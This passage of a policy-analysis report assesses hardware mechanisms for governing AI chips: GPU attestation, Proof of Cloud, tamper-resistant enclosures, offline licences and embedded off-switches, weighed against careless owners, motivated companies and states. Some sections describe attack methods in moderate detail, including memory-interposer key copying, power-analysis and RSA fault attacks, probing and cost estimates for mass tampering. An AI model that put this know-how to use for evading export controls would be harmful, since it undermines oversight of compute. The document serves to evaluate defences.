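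The attack doesn't affect the claim that a genuine H100 with approved firmware signed a message, because that claim rests on the GPU's own key. The claim that the H100 is attached to a particular server and running a particular program depends on a trustworthy CPU, so it no longer holds if the owner has a copied key. A regulator can still use GPU attestation to tell registered chips from counterfeits, but not to establish what an uncooperative owner trained. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude both memory interposers and swapped GPUs from their threat model, so their proofs about models also fail against this owner.

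Tying an attestation report more tightly to the machine that sends it would help only partly. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post by the security vendor Anjuna, discusses a flaw in systems that attest while they are still setting up an encrypted connection, which leaves the report only loosely tied to that connection. The remedy is to attest after both ends share a key. But an owner with a copied Intel key can still pass its own machine off as the protected one and relay the GPU's answers from elsewhere.

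A register of CPUs would make cheating more work, though not much more. Suppose a company has 8,000 GPUs, eight to a server, and the regulator knows which CPU belongs in each of the 1,000 servers. The company can't use one copied key for all of them, so it has to attack each server separately. Schneier estimates that the attack takes three minutes, and the Ritual engineer estimates about 15. The whole job would take between 50 and 250 hours of hands-on work, which one technician could finish in under seven weeks.

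The GPU's key is harder to reach because the GPU's memory and processor share a package, which leaves no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the connections inside risks permanently damaging the chip, and they leave such attacks out of scope. They did find some weaknesses that require no laboratory, though none exposed the GPU's private key. The H100 and its driver encrypt the contents of commands but not all of their labels, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The host can also still read a few control registers, and Nvidia has not explained what they do.

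Nvidia may eventually be able to vouch for both the CPU and the GPU itself. In 2026 it extended confidential computing to its own CPUs. This could make it easier to tie a GPU to a particular CPU, but it wouldn't solve the problem unless the CPU could also withstand attacks by its owner.

### Proof of Cloud

If the CPU can't resist physical tampering, another option is to keep attackers away from it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that a protected virtual machine is running in a known, guarded data centre. Many servers have a trusted platform module, a component with its own key that records which software the server started. In the proposed design, the cloud provider certifies this key. The verifier checks that the module's report and the CPU's report match, so an owner can't combine a module report from a Google server with a CPU report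 from a machine in a basement. The team built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs.

Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users accept only specific CPUs they know are in secure places. Intel has also published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. Any hosting company could use it, but the Ritual engineer found that the software needed had not yet shipped.

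All of these designs assume that the data-centre operator is not the attacker. In a follow-up, Rezabek (2026) describes the provider as "trusted for physical integrity and correct certificate issuance". The original argument for this trust is that a large cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Flashbots, a blockchain research company involved in the work, adds that an ordinary business has a contract with its cloud provider and can go to court.

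How much this helps a regulator depends on who the suspect is. If a Chinese company rents chips from a large cloud firm in Malaysia, the suspect is the tenant, and the cloud firm might make a good guard. But a developer that runs its own data centre would be guarding itself. A shell company set up to resell smuggled chips has no reputation to lose, so its signature gives the regulator very little assurance.

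Governments can also pressure an honest operator. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which let the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. Even a cloud company that values its reputation might cooperate under such pressure without any customer or foreign verifier finding out.

### Verdicts for the three attackers

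Attestation works well against a careless owner. It shows the verifier outdated firmware, a missing security setting or a revoked certificate, and it should keep doing so for as long as the chip makers run their verification services. The performance loss is modest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% when running well-configured models and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs. The tests used a single server, so the loss for a training run across thousands of chips is unknown.

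When a motivated company has the servers in its own building, attestation can identify a GPU but can't reliably show what the GPU computed. An attack that takes $1,000 of equipment and a few weeks of a technician's time costs very little compared with the $10 million that a diverted shipment might earn. Intel can't repair the CPUs already in use, so the only full remedy is to replace them with CPUs that have stronger memory encryption. Proof of Cloud makes reports about the workload believable again if the company is a tenant in someone else's data centre and the operator has more to lose than to gain from helping it cheat.

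A state with physical access can do all of this, and can also put a GPU in a laboratory and try to extract the key that the 2025 attacks did not extract. If the data centre is on its territory, the state may be able to order the operator to let its engineers in. A verifier should therefore give little weight to a signed report about a workload on a state's own machines, unless people the verifier trusts guard the machines.

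## Tamper resistance of chips in hostile hands

The 2025 attacks on attestation reached a CPU's keys through its memory slots. An owner who wants a GPU's keys has to open the package or infer from outside what is happening inside it. Tamper-resistant designs make this expensive, tamper-evident designs leave traces of it, and tamper-responsive designs erase the chip's secrets or disable the chip when sensors detect interference. Engineers have done little testing of these designs on AI chips, so most of the evidence comes from smart cards and the equipment banks use to guard PINs.

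### Ways into a chip

Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, who spent years breaking such devices with his students, reviews the attacks in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020). Some don't damage the chip. In a side-channel attack, for example, the attacker measures something that varies with the chip's calculations, such as its power draw or radio emissions. Paul Kocher announced the best-known version, differential power analysis, in 1998, and all the smart cards then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable. The attacker records the power draw during many encryptions, guesses one byte of the key, and computes how the draw would have varied if the guess were right. Only the right guess fits the recordings. A 16-byte key therefore takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every possible key could take 2¹²⁸. The attacker needs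 an oscilloscope, some software and training in electronics.

In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip to cause an error they can exploit. A brief drop in voltage while the chip checks its firmware's signature can make it accept an invalid one. A laser can cause similar errors once the package is open, and a single error may be enough to reveal a key. An RSA key, for example, depends on two secret primes, *p* and *q*, whose product *n* is public. Many chips save time by computing a signature separately for each prime and combining the results. If a fault corrupts only the *q* computation, the faulty signature *s* on a message *m* is still correct modulo *p*. Then *sᵉ* − *m*, where *e* is the public exponent, is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, so its greatest common divisor with *n* is *p*.

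Fault attacks require more patience than money. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results. Ansari doubts that the tiny security circuits described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* have enough room for such protections.

Probing means opening the package and touching the circuit. A millilitre of fuming nitric acid usually dissolves the resin around a smart-card chip, and second-hand probing stations have microscopes and needles fine enough to touch a wire. Unless the chip masks its calculations, a recording from one data line can be enough to reconstruct the key. If a protective layer blocks the wire, the attacker can use a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material with a precision of tens of nanometres. The operator drills through the layer, lines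 the hole with insulator, fills it with metal and adds a contact on top.

Attackers other than states can also edit circuits, since Anderson reports that laboratories rent out ion-beam machines for about $100 an hour. Skilled reverse engineers are scarce, but they can be hired too. In the late 1990s, pay-TV pirates paid commercial laboratories to reconstruct chips for them. An AI chip is harder to attack than a 1990s smart card because it has far more circuitry, smaller features and more layers of wiring.

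A laboratory may be able to extract some secrets from a chip even if doing so destroys it. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, warns that microscopes can read keys stored in fuses, which is where Nvidia stores the H100's identity key. A state might therefore destroy a few chips to obtain their keys.

### Seals, meshes and enclosures that form the key

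The simplest defences are seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing both from nuclear monitoring, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but defeating thousands of them in a filmed hall without anyone noticing would be difficult.

Bank equipment shows how tamper response developed. Early security modules had switches under the lid, so opening the case cut power to the memory and erased the keys. A maintenance engineer could disable the switches on one visit and take the keys on the next. Data-centre technicians pose the same problem, since they work for the chips' owner. Manufacturers then set the core in hard epoxy, which a patient attacker could scrape away with a knife. IBM added fine wires that triggered erasure if they broke, but an attacker could expose them slowly by sandblasting and connect a bypass. IBM's 4758, a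 leading bank processor of the early 2000s, instead had a sensing sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. The sheet was chemically similar to the resin around it, which made the conductors hard to find.

Erasure can also fail. After one module had held the same key for some years, its memory had worn so that about 90% of the relevant bits reappeared at power-up. Below about −20°C, memory can keep its contents for several seconds without power, long enough for an attacker to cut through the case and remove the chips. Good modules therefore have temperature alarms as well as a mesh.

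Another way to detect intrusion is to fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor for changes in how they reflect. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and rehearse on it. To counter this, it proposes a panel that keeps changing the reflections.

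An enclosure can also supply the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from random variations in how an object was made, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. The device measures the mesh each time it starts, computes the key and decrypts its data. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the device computes the wrong key. This method needs no battery, but a measurement can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. A PUF made from the chip's own memory cells avoids storing a key but does not protect the rest of the chip.

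Erasing a key stops the chip from signing reports, but the owner may still have a working processor. To prevent unlicensed computing, the tamper response must also disable the processor. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the processor, thousands of tiny one-time switches that scramble its configuration, or a heat-producing coating called nanothermite.

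### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, devices that store keys and compute with them. It came into force in 2019 and takes most of its content from an international standard, ISO 19790. In outline, it requires these physical protections:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special defence against tampering |
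| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of an attempt to get in |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard resin, erasure when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases secrets at once, even without external power, plus active protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults |

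The gap between the standard's levels 3 and 4 is wide because its first version adopted only the lowest three and the highest of the six levels that IBM engineers had proposed. Anderson found that experts could often break level 3 devices easily. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines.

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the top level of the FIPS 140 security standard. Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never defeated its physical protections. But they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send a sequence of permitted commands and get PINs or keys in return. A governed AI chip could fail in the same way even if its enclosure were intact. FIPS 140-3 also focuses mainly on protecting keys, so even level 4 doesn't require the device to stop computing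 after it erases them.

### Heat, power and bandwidth

A bank can seal its hardware security module in resin because the module produces little heat, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes around the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through it, and an attacker could get in through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool, or sealing a liquid loop inside and passing only its heat through the protective layer.

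A larger enclosure, perhaps around a whole rack, is easier to cool and to fit to existing equipment, but technicians often need to get inside. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Owners could install spare chips in each sealed rack, at extra cost, so that fewer failures require opening it.

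False alarms are another expense. If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, and if each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year. Making the sensors less sensitive saves chips but makes attacks harder to detect. Transport makes the right sensitivity harder to set, because a cold alarm has to go off when an attacker uses freezing spray but not in an aircraft hold at −40°C. Anderson's team bought security modules on eBay that had destroyed their secrets before they arrived. The sensors also need power in transit, from batteries or a supply in the shipping container.

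Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, since the owner can tap the cables. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all 900 gigabytes per second of an H100's traffic over its fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting the traffic to its memory would take about 11%, which is a strong reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

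### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

The best-known plan for protected AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the version described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which monitors everything entering and leaving the chip and enforces rules that authorised parties can update.

An early memo on the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), requires "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even through highly sophisticated tampering, unless the bypass leaves the device permanently inoperable. It argues that punishing a violation afterwards is little use if the violation leads to a catastrophe, so rivals need confidence that none of them can cheat. The memo also presents such chips as a way to do without chip registers, location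 checks and human inspections.

Ansari thinks that chips that reveal tampering are enough against states, even if they can't prevent it. A state laboratory can defeat a chip's protections, but it would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips. Inspectors could later find the damage by examining seals, cutting sample chips open or checking chips against a register. Ansari's model is nuclear inspection, which makes cheating risky but not impossible.

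Much of this dispute is about the purpose of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne distinguish verifying past computing from guaranteeing future behaviour. Verification has to work against a covert adversary, which evidence can deter. A guarantee must also hold against a state that openly abandons the agreement, and only a chip that disables itself will hinder that state.

The memo is therefore right that some goals require more than evidence, but no known device meets its standard. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures. Testing can't prove that no bypass exists, only that the testers didn't find one. By 2025 flexHEG's own designers had conceded, in a passage Ansari quotes, that early versions "may need to compromise on security". If a state breaks out openly, the useful question is how much a bypass would cost and how long it would take.

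### What it costs to open 10,000 chips

Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum *F* to develop an attack and then *c* to carry it out on each of *N* chips. The cost per chip is *F*/*N* + *c*. For example, if *F* = $10 million, *c* = $20,000 and *N* = 10,000, the attack costs $21,000 per chip. In a class break, where the secret from one chip unlocks all of them, the attacker pays *c* only once and the cost falls to about $1,000 per chip.

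| Number of chips | Cost per chip, each attacked separately | Cost per chip after a class break |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $120,000 | $100,200 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $10,020 |
| 10,000 | $21,000 | $1,002 |
| 100,000 | $20,100 | $100 |

These numbers don't support Ansari's claim that it is "economically implausible" for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Opening 10,000 chips would cost $210 million, about a fifth of the budget of RAND's top grade of operation. That is $21,000 per chip, less than the $30,000 price of a new one. If the attack ruined a fifth of the chips, the cost per working chip would rise to about $34,000, which a state that can't buy them legally might still pay.

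Time could be a tighter limit. At 40 hours of ion-beam work per chip, the job would take 46 machines running day and night for a year. The result depends mostly on *c*, which Petrie and Aarne find hard to estimate and which would probably fall as technicians gained practice.

Ansari's argument is stronger when the attacker has to stay hidden, because large-scale tampering is easier to detect. Suppose a state has opened 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, and inspectors examine 50 at random. Even if they recognise only half the opened chips they see, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one. This requires inspections in which the inspectors choose the chips and the state can't report the damaged ones as lost.

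Each chip also needs its own secret. Many pay-TV cards shared one key, so pirates who broke a single card could make any number of copies, whereas breaking a bank card exposes one account. An enclosure with a unique PUF key can still be protecting a shared secret. If the key mainly decrypts firmware that is the same on every chip, the attacker needs only one decrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak.

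The chip itself must also enforce the rule. If every chip needs its own authorisation to run, a key stolen from one won't unlock another. If enforcement depends on a remote server that accepts any valid report, one copied key may be enough to produce valid reports for many machines, as with the Intel key in TEE.fail. Local enforcement is also weaker when chips share an enclosure. If opening a rack costs $20,000 and frees 72 chips at once, the cost in the example drops from $21,000 to about $1,300 a chip.

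None of this helps if the attacker needs only one chip, for instance to steal the weights of a model running on it, or has a software flaw that works on every chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends varying the designs, so that one break affects only a fraction of chips, and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation. Because accelerators last about three years, an attacker would regularly have to start again.

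### Compromise at the factory

An attacker inside the supply chain can avoid the cost *c*. Ansari worries more about back doors than about laboratory attacks, and a back door planted this way would leave no damage on the enclosure, because nobody would have opened it. The attacker may not have to be a state, since Bellemare cites a warning that one malicious employee can compromise a component used in many products. The flexHEG memo treats the security of the assembly chain as out of scope, which is a large omission for a plan that requires that there be no viable bypass.

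A factory insider could also copy the keys that the manufacturer burns into chips. Bellemare favours physical unclonable functions (PUFs) partly because the chip generates its own key, so the manufacturer never has to know it. If the enclosure is fitted at a later stage, a thief can divert some chips before then. Parties to a treaty might also help design the hardware used to police them. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state steering the design towards an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat.

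One proposal for detecting back doors is to publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If every chip has the back door, inspectors need to scan only one, but they must recognise the back door among billions of transistors. If only 1% of chips have it, inspectors need to scan about 300 for a 95% chance of including one that does. Another option is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers and have the processors vote, so that a state would have to corrupt two of the manufacturers. Voting wouldn't reveal a back door in the AI chip itself, which only a few companies can make.

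### What prototypes had shown by 2026

The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still graded flexHEG as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. Developers have built parts of the system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but it is for checking what the chip is computing, not whether someone has opened it. A recruitment post by jonathan h describes enclosures that the start-up TamperSec is developing to stop nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, but it gives no test results.

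The most concrete experiment tested whether small explosives could destroy a chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported eight tests on Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The detonators cost about $9 each, and the results depended largely on where they were placed. The team set off the explosives deliberately and did not test a sensor that could recognise an attack in time, or a container that would make the device safe to ship and install.

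Tamper-evident enclosures are closer to deployment. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years of work, and that the enclosures could be deployed in one to three years. Ordinary seals would already expose a careless owner who moves or opens servers without permission. They could also deter a motivated company with a known address and a business to lose, if inspectors arrive unannounced. Inspectors can't visit a smuggling ring at an unknown site, so the ring has to overcome only the chip's own resistance, and it can hire a laboratory to help.

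If a state wants to remain in an agreement, seals and random sampling could expose its tampering with thousands of chips, but probably not with a handful. Nobody has measured how many months a self-disabling enclosure would delay a state that openly leaves the agreement.

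## Expiring licences and chips that stop without one

A tamper-responsive enclosure disables a chip only if a sensor detects the attack. A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a fresh message from a regulator. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. It suits smuggled chips because nobody has to find them to turn them off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that an "off" signal cannot be reliably sent to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

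### The licence cycle

Researchers call the general scheme offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that someone can even deliver the licences by hand. In the version that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes, the cycle works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the chip sets its usage allowance to zero.
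2. It generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and sends it to the authority, probably through the owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

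The nonce prevents an owner from recording one valid licence and feeding it to the chip for ever. Even if the authority had already issued 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new 128-bit nonce matching one used in any of them would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Another way to stop old licences from being reused is to number them. The chip records the highest number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. This works only if the owner can't restore an earlier version of the chip's record. Signing the record doesn't prevent that, because the owner can save an old signed copy and load it back later. The owner can also stockpile numbered licences and use them after the authority has stopped issuing new ones. Stockpiling doesn't work with licences tied to a nonce, because the chip accepts only a licence for the nonce it is currently waiting for.

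The counter matters just as much, since an owner who can freeze it needs only one licence. Clock cycles are convenient to count because every chip tracks them and they are a fair proxy for work done. A narrower meter is easier to evade. For example, one that counts only floating-point arithmetic misses any work the owner can shift to integer arithmetic. A chip can compare several meters to catch tampering, but a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as loss of the rest of the current licence.

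### Failing closed, failing open and slowing down

A fail-closed chip stops when its licence is missing or a check fails, while a fail-open chip keeps running, perhaps after logging a warning. Failing open is better for honest owners, because their work can continue despite a cut network cable or a bug in the licensing software. But an attacker can cut the cable on purpose, so a fail-open design does not prevent deliberate violations. It can still catch careless owners, and it can help with detection if an inspector follows up on every chip that stops reporting.

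As a compromise, a chip without a valid licence could slow down instead of stopping. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from January 2024, proposed that unlicensed chips fall back to 1% of their performance. An honest owner could still run diagnostics, but 10,000 diverted chips would do only the work of 100.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They simulated finer controls on an Nvidia A100 running language models. Cutting one of its caches to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% and hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the same cache eight times slower did the reverse. The extra circuits are tiny, but if each chip keeps 20% of its speed, 10,000 diverted chips would still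 do the work of 2,000. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can't alter the chip, so the simulations don't show how to stop its owner from undoing the slowdown.

### RAND's offline licensing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* breaks RAND's scheme into licences, meters and throttling actions. The scheme doesn't specify what to meter, but candidates include running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory, many of which modern GPUs already measure. Intel has sold a similar product, On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

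Intel's product shows that a chipmaker can run a licensing system, but it is little evidence of how well one would resist a smuggler. Rohlf (2024), in a sceptical blog post, makes a similar point about the iPhone's secure processor, which has largely held up against attack. He expects attackers to invest far more in getting round an export control than in unlocking a phone, because the reward is far greater.

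The meter is the weak point if a chipmaker reuses the counters in today's GPUs. Ansari notes that engineers designed these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, and considers reusing them the weakest approach against an adversary. A motivated company that found a suitable firmware flaw might be able to falsify the count without changing the licence or its signature.

### A licence in firmware

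*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licensing scheme that needs no new hardware. Each licence is a small signed file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip and a licence number. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. The firmware checks the licence, and the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before starting. A version counter that can only go up stops the owner from going back to older firmware that has no licence check.

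Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that chips could therefore have the feature within a year. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security hardware, though its public documents didn't include the amount of free space in its secure memory.

A chip's space for recording used licences limits how short the licences can be. The best place to record them is in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, a chip that has to last five years can't have licences shorter than 18 days. The chip also loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off, so every restart uses another fuse. If there are too few fuses, the chip can instead send the regulator a fresh nonce each time it starts, but this requires more communication.

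The design is most vulnerable to a flaw in a firmware release that the manufacturer has already signed. An attacker who finds one may be able to skip the licence check, which would be a class break for every chip that accepts that release. Rohlf adds that patching is hard when the chip is in an adversary's hands. CNAS's partial answer is to block a chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date. That forces owners to install the patch if the chip's defences still work, but it doesn't help once an attacker has disabled the licence check, because the chip then no longer needs a licence.

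### Ten thousand switches on one chip

Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to remove the single point of failure. It scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance. Each block also does a simple job the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to its address. An attacker would have to disable thousands of blocks, and may break the chip by damaging the logic next to them.

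The arithmetic is correct. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The paper's estimate of about 10 kilobytes of communication for the nonces is too low for this many blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes per chip. A cluster of 16,000 chips would send about 2.6 gigabytes at each renewal. A network can easily carry that much, but the operator of an isolated data centre may not want to export gigabytes of random-looking numbers in which somebody could hide stolen data.

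Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors leaves little room for protection against side-channel and fault attacks, which has taken up space, power and design effort on smart cards. The side-channel objection is weak for the main design, because a block that checks signatures stores only a public key and has no secret to leak. The fault-attack objection is stronger, because a block still has to reject bad licences. But even if every block were three times as large, the blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

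Reliability may be a bigger worry. The chip needs every block to work, so if each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips would fail. The blocks also share a design, so a logical flaw in one would be present in all. The paper recommends putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, which would reduce the risk from shared flaws but give engineers more to test.

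The table shows where each attacker is most likely to defeat each design.

| Design | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licensing, with existing counters | Doesn't defeat it; the chip slows at expiry | Falsifies the meter through a firmware flaw | Does the same, or tampers physically with the meter |
| Firmware licence | Doesn't defeat it; the chip stops | Bypasses the check through a flaw in a signed release, or disrupts the check physically | Does the same, or gets the manufacturer's firmware-signing key |
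| Embedded off-switches | Doesn't defeat them; the chip stops | Needs a logical flaw common to the blocks, or thousands of delicate edits per chip | Plants a back door during design or manufacture, or forges licences by breaking the signature scheme |

The entries for embedded off-switches are the least certain, because nobody has built a chip with them. A front company can evade all three designs at step 3 of the cycle, where the authority decides whether to approve.

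### What diversion yields before expiry

If licences last 90 days, 10,000 chips diverted at random times have an average of 45 days left each, or 450,000 chip-days in total. That is about half the computing time Meta used in the 54 days of its Llama 3 run for which it reported interruptions. A smuggler who can choose the time will take the chips just after a renewal and get the full 90 days from each, or 900,000 chip-days, which is slightly more than Meta used in those 54 days.

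How much the length of the licence matters depends on what the attacker wants. A $30,000 chip that would otherwise run for three years is worth only about $1,200 if it runs for 45 days. That should deter a reseller, and cutting the licence to a week would deter them little more. A state that wants to complete one large training run cares about total computing time, so the difference between a week and 90 days is very large for it.

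These figures assume that the authority learns of the diversion immediately. If it doesn't, a front company can keep renewing the licence, and the expected use is the average delay before discovery plus half the length of a licence. Suppose inspectors visit once a year and diversions happen at random times between visits. The average delay is then about 182 days, so a diverted chip runs for an average of about 228 days with 90-day licences and 198 with 30-day licences. Visiting every six months would reduce the average to 136 days even with 90-day licences. Once licences are reasonably short, better inspections reduce the expected use more than shorter licences do.

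The calculation also depends on whether the licence expires on a calendar date or after a set number of clock cycles, since only the first kind runs down while a smuggled chip sits in a warehouse. But both of Petrie's designs lose their current allowance when the power goes off, so anyone who unplugs a chip to move it loses the 45 days. With the firmware licence, a smuggler could still bring along unused licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after an owner proves it has used its old ones. With embedded off-switches, the chip generates new nonces when it restarts, so licences for the old nonces are useless.

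That leaves diversions in which the chip never moves, such as when a government seizes a data centre with the power on or a forbidden customer logs in from abroad. The attacker can then use the whole remaining allowance.

### Short licences and outages

A licensing system that fails closed will sometimes stop honest owners' chips. Suppose chips renew only when their licences run out, the expiry dates are spread evenly, and the authority's service goes down for three days. About 3% of chips with 90-day licences would stop, as would about 43% of those with seven-day licences. Losing even 3% could halt a training run that needs thousands of chips at once.

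Early renewal prevents this. If chips renew their 90-day licences when 30 days remain, an outage shorter than 30 days doesn't affect honest owners. But a diverted chip then has between 30 and 90 days left, so the average rises from 45 to 60. A longer buffer against outages therefore also gives a thief more time. A seven-day licence renewed when three days remain keeps honest owners' chips running through a three-day outage and gives a thief five days on average, which seems better if the authority can reliably restore its service within three days.

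For isolated data centres, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests longer licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup when the network fails. After a power cut, every chip with embedded off-switches restarts with an allowance of zero, and a large cluster needs thousands of new licences per chip before it can do anything. Renewing early therefore doesn't help if the power cut also takes out the network.

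Owners can plan for these failures if they know the rules in advance. A regulator could, for example, let a hospital's chips slow down for a week before stopping, but make chips exported to a place where diversion is common stop immediately. This would require different licence terms for different owners, and a motivated company would then try to pass as a hospital to get the more lenient terms.

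### Chips without the feature

None of this affects chips without a licence check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects a long transition in which much of the world's computing power stays outside any such system, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the pool of ungoverned chips grows while the mechanisms are in development. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued, the ungoverned stock would be 2.3 times as large after a year, when a firmware licence might be ready, and about 28 times as large after four years.

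Once every new chip had the feature, the share of chips without it would fall to an eighth after 30 months at the same pace. Their number would fall much more slowly, and the number matters more than the share to an attacker who needs 10,000 chips. Rohlf argues that there is no protection unless every capable chip has the mechanism, because an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power. That claim is too strong when the attacker is a smuggler, who may find that the remaining unlicensed chips are slow, worn out or expensive. It is more accurate for China, which can also make its own chips.

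A firmware update could bring some existing chips into the licensing system. Petrie suggests making the update a legal duty, or a condition of keeping a warranty or buying more chips easily. Owners would prove by attestation that they had installed the update and could no longer reverse it. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would probably comply, and a careless owner would comply after enough reminders. Smugglers have no warranty to lose, so the update would miss many of the chips that regulators most want to reach.

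### Keys that nobody can replace

Anyone who learns to forge the authority's signatures can issue licences for every chip that uses that signature scheme, without opening any of the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the authority's public key into the circuit during manufacture, so that nobody can change it. The main design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. If ECDSA were broken, the authority could not switch circuits already made to another scheme.

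This risk became less remote in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the problem is mathematical, programmers can't remove it by fixing code. The companies named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

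ECDSA is one of the older schemes that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Although the announcement doesn't establish that ECDSA is broken, it would now be reckless to rely on it alone to secure a chip that will reach customers in a few years and run for several more. An AI company can change the software on its servers by next summer, but a hardwired signature checker can't be updated, so the chip's owner has to buy another chip.

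Choosing a post-quantum scheme doesn't fully solve the problem either, because that scheme may also prove weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK protected no production systems, so the attack did no harm, but a chipmaker that had hardwired it early could not have replaced it in those chips. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency was urging organisations in December to build systems that can change algorithms, which a hardwired block can't do.

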